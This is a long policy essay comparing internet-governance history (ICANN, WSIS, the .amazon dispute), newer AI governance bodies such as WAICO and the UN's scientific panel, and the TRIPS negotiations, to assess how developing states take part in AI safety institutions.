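Every computer on the internet has a number, its IP address, and the domain name system lets people use names instead. When someone types who.int, their computer must first find the machines that keep the list of names ending in .int. That information is in the root zone, a short file listing every top-level domain, such as .int, .com or .ke, and the machines responsible for each. In 1998 thirteen root servers held the file, and twelve of them copied their updates daily from the thirteenth. Whoever controls the master copy can add or delete a top-level domain worldwide.

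ICANN coordinates the root zone, allocates blocks of IP addresses to regional registries and keeps the register of technical codes that networks need to work together. These jobs grew out of US government-funded research. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, kept the lists for years under contract to the Defense Department's research agency. Once businesses came to depend on the internet, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, decided to hand the work to a private non-profit company and explained how in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998).

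A few commenters on the plan wanted the UN or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to manage names and addresses. NTIA disagreed and wrote that neither national governments nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing them. Others complained that a headquarters in the United States would impose American law on the internet. NTIA replied that the company had to be based somewhere and that any other location would attract similar complaints.

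ICANN was incorporated in California in September 1998 and signed its first agreement with the US Commerce Department that November (ICANN 1998). Under a separate contract that began in 2000, ICANN processed changes to the root zone, but the department had to approve each one. The department is not known to have used this power against another country's domain, but a government on bad terms with Washington had no guarantee that it never would.

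### A committee open to every government

Other governments could join ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, whose membership the board decided to open to all of them (ICANN, *Bylaw Changes Regarding Governmental Advisory Committee*, 1999). The committee sends the board one non-voting liaison, according to ICANNWiki. ICANN must consider the committee's advice on public policy but need not follow it, according to the committee's operating principles (Governmental Advisory Committee, 2025).

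The United States sat on this committee on the same terms as Senegal, but only the United States also held the contract. The committee's strongest advice requires consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, so one government that prefers the current arrangement can weaken a request from all the others. Taking part also requires money and staff. ICANN meets several times a year on different continents, and much of the work between meetings is done through long technical documents, which a ministry with two telecommunications officials will struggle to read.

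Governments recognised in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) that many developing countries still face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in digital policy-making. Opening the AI safety Network to every state would leave the same gap in participation unless someone also paid for developing countries' staff.

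### The World Summits and the Tunis compromise

Governments that wanted more than an advisory role took the question to the UN, where each has an equal vote. Taking an issue to another institution in the hope of a better result is called forum shifting. It can work even if the new forum never makes a decision, because the people who run the old forum may make concessions to keep the new one from deciding.

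The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Delegates in Geneva agreed on general principles for the internet but not on how to govern it, according to *WSIS+20*, a commentary on the internet industry site CircleID. A UN working group then proposed a discussion forum and left open what part governments should play. In June 2005, during these talks, the US government announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone.

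That November, the World Summit on the Information Society adopted a compromise, the Tunis Agenda. In it, the summit recognised that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and called for "enhanced cooperation" among them on public policy, though not on day-to-day technical matters. It also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The forum would be open to companies and civil society as well as governments but would have "no oversight function", and the US contract continued as before.

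The EU, like developing states, wanted change. The European Commission (2006) wrote that the EU had argued for governments to have a specific role on the main public policy questions, and the Commission considered the summit a success.

The IGF has met every year since 2006, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around it. Enhanced cooperation, which might have given governments some control, led to two UN working groups, whose reports were controversial by CircleID's account, but to no new institution. The United States gave up very little by letting its critics have a forum for discussion.

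### Dubai, 2012

The ITU, unlike the IGF, can host negotiations on binding rules. In December 2012 it held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Delegates argued over network security, spam and whether states, as well as individuals, have a right of access to telecommunications services. They settled the last point by a vote, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. The United States and others refused to sign, saying the rules encouraged internet censorship, according to DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012).

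Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did. ITU's *The treaty signing process explained* puts the signatories' population at about 3.8 billion, or over 60 per cent of the world's total. The world had some seven billion people in 2012, so the share was nearer 54 per cent. The 55 states that did not sign accounted for most of the internet's traffic (CircleID, 2012).

The Global South did not vote as a bloc. Brazil, China, Nigeria and South Africa are on the ITU's list of signatories, while India, Kenya, Chile, Colombia and Peru are not. Of the nine states that now belong to the AI safety Network alongside the EU, only Singapore and South Korea signed. A missing signature did not always mean disagreement, since many delegations wanted to consult their capitals first.

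The 1988 treaty still governed dealings between signatories and non-signatories, so the conference had in effect created two sets of rules, as Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* noted. This made little difference to people online. Someone in Lagos could still reach a website in Chicago, because the new treaty had not changed the root zone.

### The end of the US contract

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the agency monitored communications abroad. The disclosures damaged the claim that the United States was a neutral caretaker of the internet, although the monitoring did not depend on the root zone. In October the heads of ICANN and several other technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for ICANN's functions to become global more quickly. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the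 agency had reportedly monitored, agreed to host an international meeting on internet governance, NETmundial, in São Paulo the following April.

The US government acted before that meeting. On 14 March 2014 it announced that it would give up its role, a step the Commerce Department called "the final phase of the privatization" of the domain name system (Lever, 2014, *US to relinquish key oversight role for Internet*). The head of the ITU welcomed the news. But the United States said in the announcement that it would not accept a replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation (excerpted in Network Neutrality Squad, *NTIA Announces Intent to Transition Key Internet Domain Name Functions*). The contract ended on 1 October 2016.

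Under ICANN's new bylaws, a community of companies, technical bodies, user groups and governments can jointly remove the board, and no government took over oversight. Governments also gained some protection for their advice. An early proposal would have required a vote of two-thirds of the board to reject advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which a critic in CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called a "governmental veto". ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) lowered the threshold to 60 per cent, limited it to consensus advice and gave the board no new duty to carry the advice out. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* confirms that the 60 per cent rule took effect.

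People disagree about why the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN. One view is that it was carrying out its original plan. NTIA wrote in 1998 that it would prefer to finish the handover before 2000, and gave 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date. Senator John D. Rockefeller said in a statement reproduced by ICANN (2014) that the country had been committed to the transfer since 1998.

The other view is that foreign pressure forced the change. CircleID (2014) noted that the announcement followed about 15 years of argument over the American role. The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for investors in domain names, said in *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014) that it had already expected the events that began in Montevideo to dominate ICANN's next meeting.

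The 1998 plan explains the form of the handover better than its date. The United States gave control to a private body, as it had proposed, and ruled out the intergovernmental body that many critics wanted. But it missed its own deadline by sixteen years and announced halfway through that it meant to keep its role, so it was probably not just following the plan. The surveillance scandal is the most likely reason it acted in 2014, although the evidence is mainly the order of events.

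It is hard to say how much of the pressure for the 2016 reform came from excluded developing states. Brazil mattered a good deal, but European governments and American technology companies afraid of losing foreign customers probably did too. ICANN also had its own motives. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, quoted in CircleID (2014), said it wanted autonomy, "like all organizations". The reform is therefore weak evidence that excluded states can force a change by themselves, and better evidence that a long campaign can succeed when a scandal gives it powerful allies.

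### What advice achieved in the .amazon dispute

In April 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon as a top-level domain. ICANN's reviewers gave the application the maximum score and separately found that the name did not count as geographic under ICANN's rules. Brazil and Peru objected that a private company would control a name that the region might need for public purposes, such as protecting the rainforest. At a GAC meeting in Durban in July 2013, about 18 delegations supported them and none opposed them, so the committee advised the board to refuse the application. The United States could have prevented consensus by objecting, but it had said beforehand that it would stay neutral.

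The board's committee for new domains refused the application in May 2014. An ICANN executive later testified that consensus advice from governments set a bar "too high for the Board to say no", according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017). Even before the reform, governments' advice could be close to a veto as long as no government objected to it.

Amazon challenged the refusal before an independent panel and won. The panel found that the board had deferred too much to governments. The GAC had given no reasons for its advice, and the board should have judged for itself whether a sound public interest supported it. Because the panel applied the 2014 bylaws, its decision did not test the 60 per cent rule.

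That rule did not help the objection later, because it covers only consensus advice, and in late 2017 the GAC's members could agree only to ask the board to keep encouraging negotiations. The Amazon states restated their case in a letter to ICANN (Mendoza, 2018), but the board let the application proceed in 2019, and .amazon entered the root zone in 2020. *Amazon governments not playing ball with Amazon’s .amazon* (Murphy, 2022) reports that Brazil's representative was still protesting two years later and that the treaty organisation of the eight Amazon states had turned down an offer from the company.

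The governments delayed one of the world's largest companies by about eight years and got it to negotiate, which is more than most states can do to an AI laboratory today, but they did not stop it. It is also unclear whether they spoke for the region. Residents complained in Best Bits' *We, the people in the Amazon, would like you to stop talking* that no side had asked for their opinion.

### The UN review of December 2025

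The disagreement returned in the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summits' results. G77 members complained that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect developing countries, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Some Global South governments, Russia and others wanted to add a governmental track to the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the existing forum refused because this would have changed its mixed character.

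The General Assembly adopted the outcome without a vote on 17 December 2025. It made the IGF a permanent UN forum and called on the forum to develop a dialogue among governments, with companies and civil society taking part. The G77 and China considered the outcome as a whole too weak, while the United States stated reservations about many paragraphs. States that had asked for authority over the internet in 2003 now had a permanent place to discuss it, but control of the root zone did not change.

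### Why states stayed, and whether AI would hold them

In all this time no major government moved its citizens to a rival root. A naming system becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. If Brazil had set up its own root in 2005 and copied every entry from the existing one, its citizens would have stayed connected, but Brazil would have gained little. If it had changed the entries, the same name might have led to different websites in São Paulo and Lisbon. NTIA warned of such collisions in 1998, when several alternative roots already existed and only a fraction of internet users could see them. Russia passed a law in 2019 to create a national version of the naming system, chiefly in case it lost its connection to the outside world, but it has not abandoned the common root.

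What states would have lost by leaving may not fully explain why they stayed. The system worked well, and even the Tunis Agenda credits the existing arrangements with making the internet robust. ICANN also required little of governments, which kept authority over their own country domains. It therefore never had to rely on its weak input legitimacy to get them to accept a burdensome demand, whereas an AI safety body would have to rely on its own legitimacy if it told a state to give up a useful model.

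AI has no equivalent of the root zone. If Indonesia's health ministry replaces an American model with a Chinese one, its staff will have to adjust and retest their software, but they can still exchange records and messages with everyone they dealt with before. Governments may depend heavily on a few suppliers of chips and models, and a supplier can threaten to cut them off, but this dependence weakens as soon as a rival offers something comparable. An alternative root would have been nearly useless to a country that adopted it alone, even if it was technically better.

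AI has some weaker network effects. Programmers write tools for the most widely used chips, which makes those chips more useful and harder to abandon. States that share warnings about AI incidents learn more as more states join, though a state that stays outside loses only the information. If AI agents from different countries begin to deal with one another routinely, they may need a common register of identities, and whoever ran it would have a position similar to ICANN's. This is speculative, and no register has that position now.

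The United States could take eighteen years to hand over its oversight of ICANN because the governments that resented its role kept using the system anyway. The states that run AI safety institutions should not count on having that long. A government that dislikes their rules can switch to models from a supplier that does not apply them, or support a rival body such as China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Either would be much easier than leaving the internet's common root.

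## The AI institutions that developing states are joining and founding

Governments that dislike the existing AI safety institutions now have other bodies to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Earlier that month the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and in November it held a summit on AI safety with Barbados. Developing states have far more seats in these forums than in the ten-member Network, but none is known to have access to frontier models before their release.

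### WAICO's members and powers

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), so China went further than ICANN's critics, who had taken their complaint to the UN.

Dominica signed the agreement on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought WAICO to 37 members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Besides China, 32 members are in the Global South by region, and the remaining four are Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population,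 but both shares are closer to two fifths. China alone has over 40 per cent of the members' combined population.

WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards.

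The signatories included safety among WAICO's aims, along with making AI beneficial and fair. But the summaries by SESEC, Xinhua and RCC mention no duty to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release. They also don't give the Council's voting rule or the members' financial contributions. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it.

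A state that signs a treaty is normally bound by it only after ratifying it. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to approve it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Guo named no other state that had ratified it. He also said China would work to bring the organisation into operation, so it was probably still being set up almost four months after the ceremony.

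Some members also take part in Western-led bodies. Kenya belongs to the Network, and Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Kenya's dual membership is the most relevant to safety, because its officials could take testing methods from the Network to Shanghai.

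India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that India's World prepared with AI assistance, describes India as the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out. It attributes the decision to India's relations with China and concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies. India is also outside the Network, so its absence from WAICO does not mean it has sided with the West.

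### China's interests and the influence of smaller members

President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, together with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia, Africa and the BRICS countries. If the places were split equally among only WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year, roughly the staff of a small AI safety institute. Xi did not announce that any of the courses would teach people to evaluate models, but if some did, the offer could matter a good deal to a country like Togo.

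China has its own reasons to be generous. Blablová thinks WAICO may help China by giving it more partners, reliable support for its positions at the UN and openings for Chinese AI products, more than by shaping principles. So far, she says, the organisation mostly brings together activities that China already carries out with individual countries. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, thinks China has the larger aim of normalising a model of governance in which states control information and human rights law does little to restrain them. China could do this by training officials and setting technical standards, even if WAICO never replaces another institution.

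Chinese laboratories give away capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and so take customers from American companies that charge for access. The economist Alicia García Herrero points out that this also makes it hard for the laboratories to earn a profit. A government that builds its health service around such a model could keep its copy, but would have no guarantee that the laboratory could afford to make the next one.

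The training can still be useful despite these motives, and the United States has motives for its offers too. At the New Delhi summit in February, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States wanted the world to use American AI technology, from chips upwards. A developing state can reasonably take courses from both. But if its programmers, regulations and public services all adapt to one supplier, it will find it harder to disagree with that supplier's government later.

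A small member's influence in WAICO will depend heavily on the voting rule. If each member has one vote, the African members could outvote China thirteen to one, although China could still decline to pay for what they chose. If votes depend on contributions, China will probably dominate. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, works this way. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, so it can block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. A consensus rule would give Dominica a formal veto, but few small states would want to use one against China, the host.

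The eight states that signed at the end of July accepted a text that others had finished. By the standard that Okolo and Raji apply to Western agreements, this does not count as full inclusion, whatever influence those states gain later. It is harder to judge whether the 28 states that signed with China on the first day were fully included, because there is little public information about who negotiated the agreement. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had made inroads in Southeast Asia through training.

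Smaller members have one source of influence that they lack in the Network. China needs them because an organisation for the Global South with few members from the Global South would be embarrassing. They have the most leverage before they ratify, and could use it to ask for chips, better training or tests of Chinese models in their own languages.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

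The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give governments and others a place to discuss what to do. The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of an August 2025 resolution, sets out their terms of reference. Neither body can regulate companies or give orders to governments.

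The Panel has forty members, who serve as individual experts, not as their countries' delegates. The General Assembly approved them by a large majority in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). American researchers can still contribute to the science, but the objections may make it harder for the Panel to learn what the US government knows about unreleased models. The Panel works from existing research, so it depends on what laboratories and institutes choose to publish.

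The Panel's first outputs, including its finding about mistranslated medicines, deal with harms that the frontier institutes have largely neglected. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) summarised the brief on building AI capacity that the Panel released on 22 November. AI models still perform much worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. The Panel therefore saw value in countries testing models in their own languages to find where the models fail. Such tests need speakers of the language and people who know how patients or farmers phrase questions, and spending in London or Washington will not fully replace them.

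The Global Dialogue's Geneva meeting brought in many governments that had taken little part in earlier AI discussions, and a second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. According to TNW, citing Reuters, the United States argued in Geneva that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Neither position would have required AI laboratories to accept new controls.

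Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, argued afterwards in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that we already have a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks and that the problem is putting known measures into practice. This is plausible for testing methods, since the Network's guidance is public. It is less convincing for deciding who should be able to stop a dangerous release, because governments still disagree about that.

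Civil-society groups from the Global South wanted the Dialogue to do much more. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two coalitions declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because it lets powerful corporations act with impunity. They asked for public computing power, an end to the unfair extraction of labour and minerals, and obligations based on each country's responsibility and means, but none of their five main demands is about testing frontier models.

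The coalitions blamed Chinese companies as well as American ones for the concentration of AI infrastructure. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai therefore cannot automatically claim to speak for the people those coalitions represent, even when it can claim to speak for their governments.

### The Bridgetown summit

The Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026, was closer in subject to the work of the frontier institutions. Organisers expected about 150 participants, including AI executives, heads of safety institutes, members of the Panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Global Issues reported beforehand that the discussions would exclude military uses of AI and that the hosts planned no negotiated outcome.

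Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that could not carry these out alone. According to Xinhua, he urged governments to develop the framework within a year, which is short by UN standards but less so for a nonbinding text. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

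Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it. Support from the states with leading laboratories matters more, because independent evaluators cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees or the developer's government compels it, and a non-binding framework does not oblige either to act. Greater openness about incidents and near misses, which Guterres also requested, might be easier to obtain, because companies can describe many failures without revealing how their models work.

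The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's summary, the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. As reported, neither the Call nor the fund came with a sum of money.

Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Several governments would share each pool, and companies and philanthropies would help pay for it, so that every country had at least a basic level of computing power. This matters for safety because evaluators have to run a model many times to test it properly, and the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run. A Caribbean pool could let specialists in Barbados and Jamaica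 test such a model without each country building a data centre. Members would need to reserve time for testing, because businesses might otherwise use all of it for commercial services. A pool would not give testers access to closed models, which stay on their developers' computers.

Governments brought some firmer proposals to Bridgetown. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. This condition would put more pressure on AI laboratories than anything else reported from the summit. It would work best for the European Union and other large markets, unless small states applied it together.

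### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

Aneja's Digital Futures Lab and its partners launched this network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. The other founding partners include ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Governments are not members, but the Indian government has supported the network, and Abhishek Singh of its AI programme said his team had taken part in the early discussions.

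The partners planned five projects within a year. Digital Watch lists them as multilingual benchmarks, procurement guidelines, a classification of gender-related harms, research on evaluation methods and an assessment of AI in health information systems. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem such an assessment might find. In one local language, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", and a model that misunderstands it may fail to recognize an emergency.

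The network has no power over companies, but its work on procurement could give governments some power over them. A ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a published test, which gives the supplier a financial reason to fix it. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Losing a contract would be a modest penalty, and the threat would work only if the ministry had an alternative to the system.

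Microsoft offered to invest in infrastructure and share data. The network probably needs such help, but it would be evaluating products from the same industry, so it should disclose its funding and not let companies approve its results. Several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre wanted them to coordinate. Otherwise, the same few specialists could spend much of their time attending meetings of the different networks.

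### Do the new bodies split the rules, spread safety work or only talk?

The fear that the new bodies will split the world's AI rules applies mainly to WAICO. China founded it outside the UN, and its functions include technical standards. At the Shanghai conference, China also released an initiative on how AI agents should identify, trust and work with one another. If WAICO's members adopted a Chinese system for this while other countries adopted an American one, agents from the two groups might be unable to work together. That incompatibility would be harder to undo than a disagreement between two declarations.

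So far, though, there are few rules to split, because the Network's guidance is voluntary and WAICO has not published any. WAICO's members have committed to supporting the UN, and several also belong to Western-led groups. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that even at the Shanghai conference, the Chinese scholar Xue Lan urged international organisations to prevent global rules from fragmenting. The rules could still split without any government choosing it. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents, so a country's choice of supplier might determine which standards it follows.

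There is better evidence that some of these bodies complement the older ones. The Network's list of agreed practices includes testing in neglected languages, which its ten members can't achieve by themselves. The Panel and the research network have both taken up this work. Gill also wants the UN framework to help countries build safety systems at home. These are mostly plans, and the research network's five projects will give an early indication of whether they produce usable tests.

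WAICO could complement the Western institutes in a way that the UN bodies could not. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or manipulate into bypassing their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Developing countries use these models because they are cheap. If WAICO persuaded Chinese laboratories to test their models more rigorously, it could reduce risks in places where the American and British institutes have little influence. It is uncertain whether WAICO's members would ask for that. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. Mongolia is not on SESEC's list of members, but many of the listed governments may well share his priorities.

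The description "talking shop" fits the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit best, because neither produced a binding commitment or could make a company open a model to inspection. Discussion can still help a government that is hearing about these risks for the first time, and the Network itself mostly produces advice. But the Network's American and British members run institutes that have tested models before release under agreements with their developers. The new bodies have no known agreements of this kind.

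China could change this for WAICO, since it has authority over laboratories that, in García Herrero's assessment, approach frontier quality. Any member with enough computing power can test an open-weight model after its publication, but nobody can recall the copies if testing reveals a problem, so testing is most valuable in the weeks before publication. If China offered to let specialists from Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia examine Chinese models during those weeks, that would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than the word "safe" in the founding agreement.

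## TRIPS: rules accepted under pressure and how states carried them out

TRIPS places burdensome obligations on developing states, which no AI body they have joined is known to do. Many members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rewrote their patent and copyright laws to comply with TRIPS after years of opposing such an agreement. They had seats in the negotiations, so this is a case of unequal influence rather than outright exclusion.

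### What TRIPS requires

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed period. Before TRIPS, each government largely decided what to protect and for how long. The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, allowed states to refuse patents on medicines, and many did, according to South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), a brief from a think tank that developing countries run jointly.

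TRIPS requires members to make patents available in every field of technology and to protect them for at least twenty years. It also sets minimum terms for copyright, trademarks and other rights, and owners must be able to enforce their rights in court and at the border. If a WTO panel rules against a member and the member does not change its law, the country that complained can raise tariffs on the member's exports, including goods unrelated to patents.

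India had the most to change. Its 1970 patent law protected the process for making a medicine but not the medicine itself, and that protection lasted only seven years. Indian companies developed their own ways to make foreign drugs and sold them at a fraction of the world price within three to five years of the drugs' launch abroad. Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (2008) cites a 2002 World Bank estimate that carrying out TRIPS would cost India $903 million a year, Brazil $530 million and China $5.1 billion.

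The treaty also left governments some choices, which lawyers call flexibilities. A government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone else make a patented product without the patent owner's consent. It can allow imports of patented goods that the owner sells more cheaply abroad, and it can decide what counts as inventive. Most of the later disputes were about these choices.

### How developing states came to accept it

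In the early 1980s developing states tried to loosen the Paris Convention at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency where each state has one vote, but the talks failed. Watal (2025), one of India's negotiators, surmises in her memoir *WTO TRIPS Agreement* that the attempt frightened developed countries into moving intellectual property negotiations to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The stronger states changed forums to avoid being outvoted, whereas ICANN's critics later did so to gain votes.

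GATT ministers opened a new round of trade talks in 1986 with a vague mandate on intellectual property. Most developing countries thought it concerned counterfeit goods. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan wanted a much broader agreement, and by 1988 they had written a text very close to the final treaty. India and Brazil argued that WIPO should handle standards of protection, but they gave way in April 1989, on a day an Indian columnist called a "Black Wednesday for India".

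In *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), edited by Watal and Taubman, A. V. Ganesan, who became India's chief negotiator that year, names American pressure as the main reason for the retreat. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair, and Congress extended it to weak patent protection in 1984. India feared retaliation against its garment exports. Brazil was already under American sanctions because it did not patent medicines. Celso Amorim, who negotiated for Brazil, said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities* (2017) that the whole time "we were negotiating under pressure, under duress". *Developing Countries and International Intellectual Property Standard-Setting* (Drahos, 2000) similarly attributes developing countries' lack of influence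 to "webs of coercion" that the United States and the European Union maintained.

Threats were only one reason states accepted TRIPS. India was beginning to open its economy and wanted to look constructive. The Brazilian government that took office in 1990 already expected to allow patents on medicines and tried to get concessions on agriculture in return. The round was also a "single undertaking", so a country had to accept every agreement or none. A state that rejected TRIPS would have lost the new rules on textiles and farm goods and faced Section 301 alone. India also saw some protection in the WTO's dispute system, because a panel's ruling seemed safer than a decision made in Washington.

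Much of the drafting took place in a group of about ten developed and ten developing countries, which met informally and kept no records. Trade diplomats call these small, invitation-only sessions "Green Room" meetings. Watal lists the sixteen most active participants, and none is African. Deere estimates that no more than twenty developing countries had the staff and expertise to follow the talks closely. Fourteen developing countries submitted their own draft in 1990, but by Watal's account it was too general and its sponsors did not defend it well once the discussion became technical.

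Yet technical work by one developing country, India, did change the text. Late in 1990 the United States wanted to allow compulsory licences for only a few reasons. Watal, negotiating for India, proposed regulating the conditions of a licence instead of the reasons for it, and covering compulsory licences together with governments' own use of patented inventions, which American agencies relied on. The European Union, Canada and Japan supported the idea, leaving the United States isolated. The resulting Article 31 lets a government license a patent on the merits of each case, which became very important once AIDS medicines existed. India could do this because it took part in the negotiations and had a negotiator who knew patent law. A state outside the AI safety Network has no such opportunity, however good its specialists are.

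### Deadlines, extensions and the mailbox

Developing states had extra time to comply. The least developed countries, which the UN classifies by income and other measures, had the most time.

| Members and obligation | First deadline | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Developed states, nearly all duties | 1996 | Passed |
| Developing states, most duties | 2000 | Passed |
| Developing states, product patents in fields they had not covered | 2005 | Passed |
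| Least developed countries, most duties | 2006 | July 2034 |
| Least developed countries, patents on medicines | 2006 | 2033 |

The long delay for the poorest states was partly a legal right. Under IPPT's *Article 66*, the WTO's TRIPS council "shall" extend the period when a least developed country makes a reasoned request. The council did so in 2005, 2013 and 2021. Hold and Mercurio (2013) describe the second extension as an acceptance of reality. Under the latest extension, the poorest members do not have to apply most of TRIPS until 39 years after it took effect.

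India used its extra years to postpone patents on medicines (Rangnekar 2007, *Context and Ambiguity*). But from the first day, a country that postponed these patents had to accept applications and keep them in a "mailbox" with their filing dates, and in some cases had to grant exclusive marketing rights in the meantime (Geuze, *Implementation of TRIPS*). Piragibe dos Santos Tarragô, Brazil's chief negotiator, complains in Watal and Taubman's collection that these provisions could make the ten-year delay much shorter in practice.

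India's government created its mailbox by temporary decree, which lapsed in March 1995 after Parliament failed to pass a permanent law. Officials then told the patent offices to keep storing applications. The United States complained to the WTO in 1996. India answered that the offices were doing what TRIPS required, but a WTO panel and then the Appellate Body ruled against it in 1997. The instruction to the offices contradicted India's Patents Act, so a competitor might have persuaded an Indian court to throw out the applications. Parliament changed the law in 1999.

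Governments usually find it easier to pass a required law (formal compliance) than to get officials and courts to act on it (practical compliance). In the mailbox case, India complied in practice without having the law, because officials could file patent applications quietly, while legislators had to vote in public for something many Indians resented.

### Section 3(d) and the Novartis ruling

India began to grant patents on medicines in 2005, when an amendment brought its patent law into full compliance with TRIPS, according to *No Pills for Poor People* (Rangnekar 2005). Parliament added a condition, Section 3(d), under which a new form of a known substance is not an invention unless it is significantly more effective. The condition was meant to stop companies from renewing their monopolies by making small changes to old drugs.

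The Swiss company Novartis had filed a mailbox application for a crystalline form of imatinib, the active ingredient of its leukaemia drug Glivec. The patent office refused it under Section 3(d). In April 2013 India's Supreme Court upheld the refusal and held that for a medicine, "efficacy" means therapeutic efficacy. Novartis had evidence that the body absorbed the new form better, but had not shown that this benefited patients.

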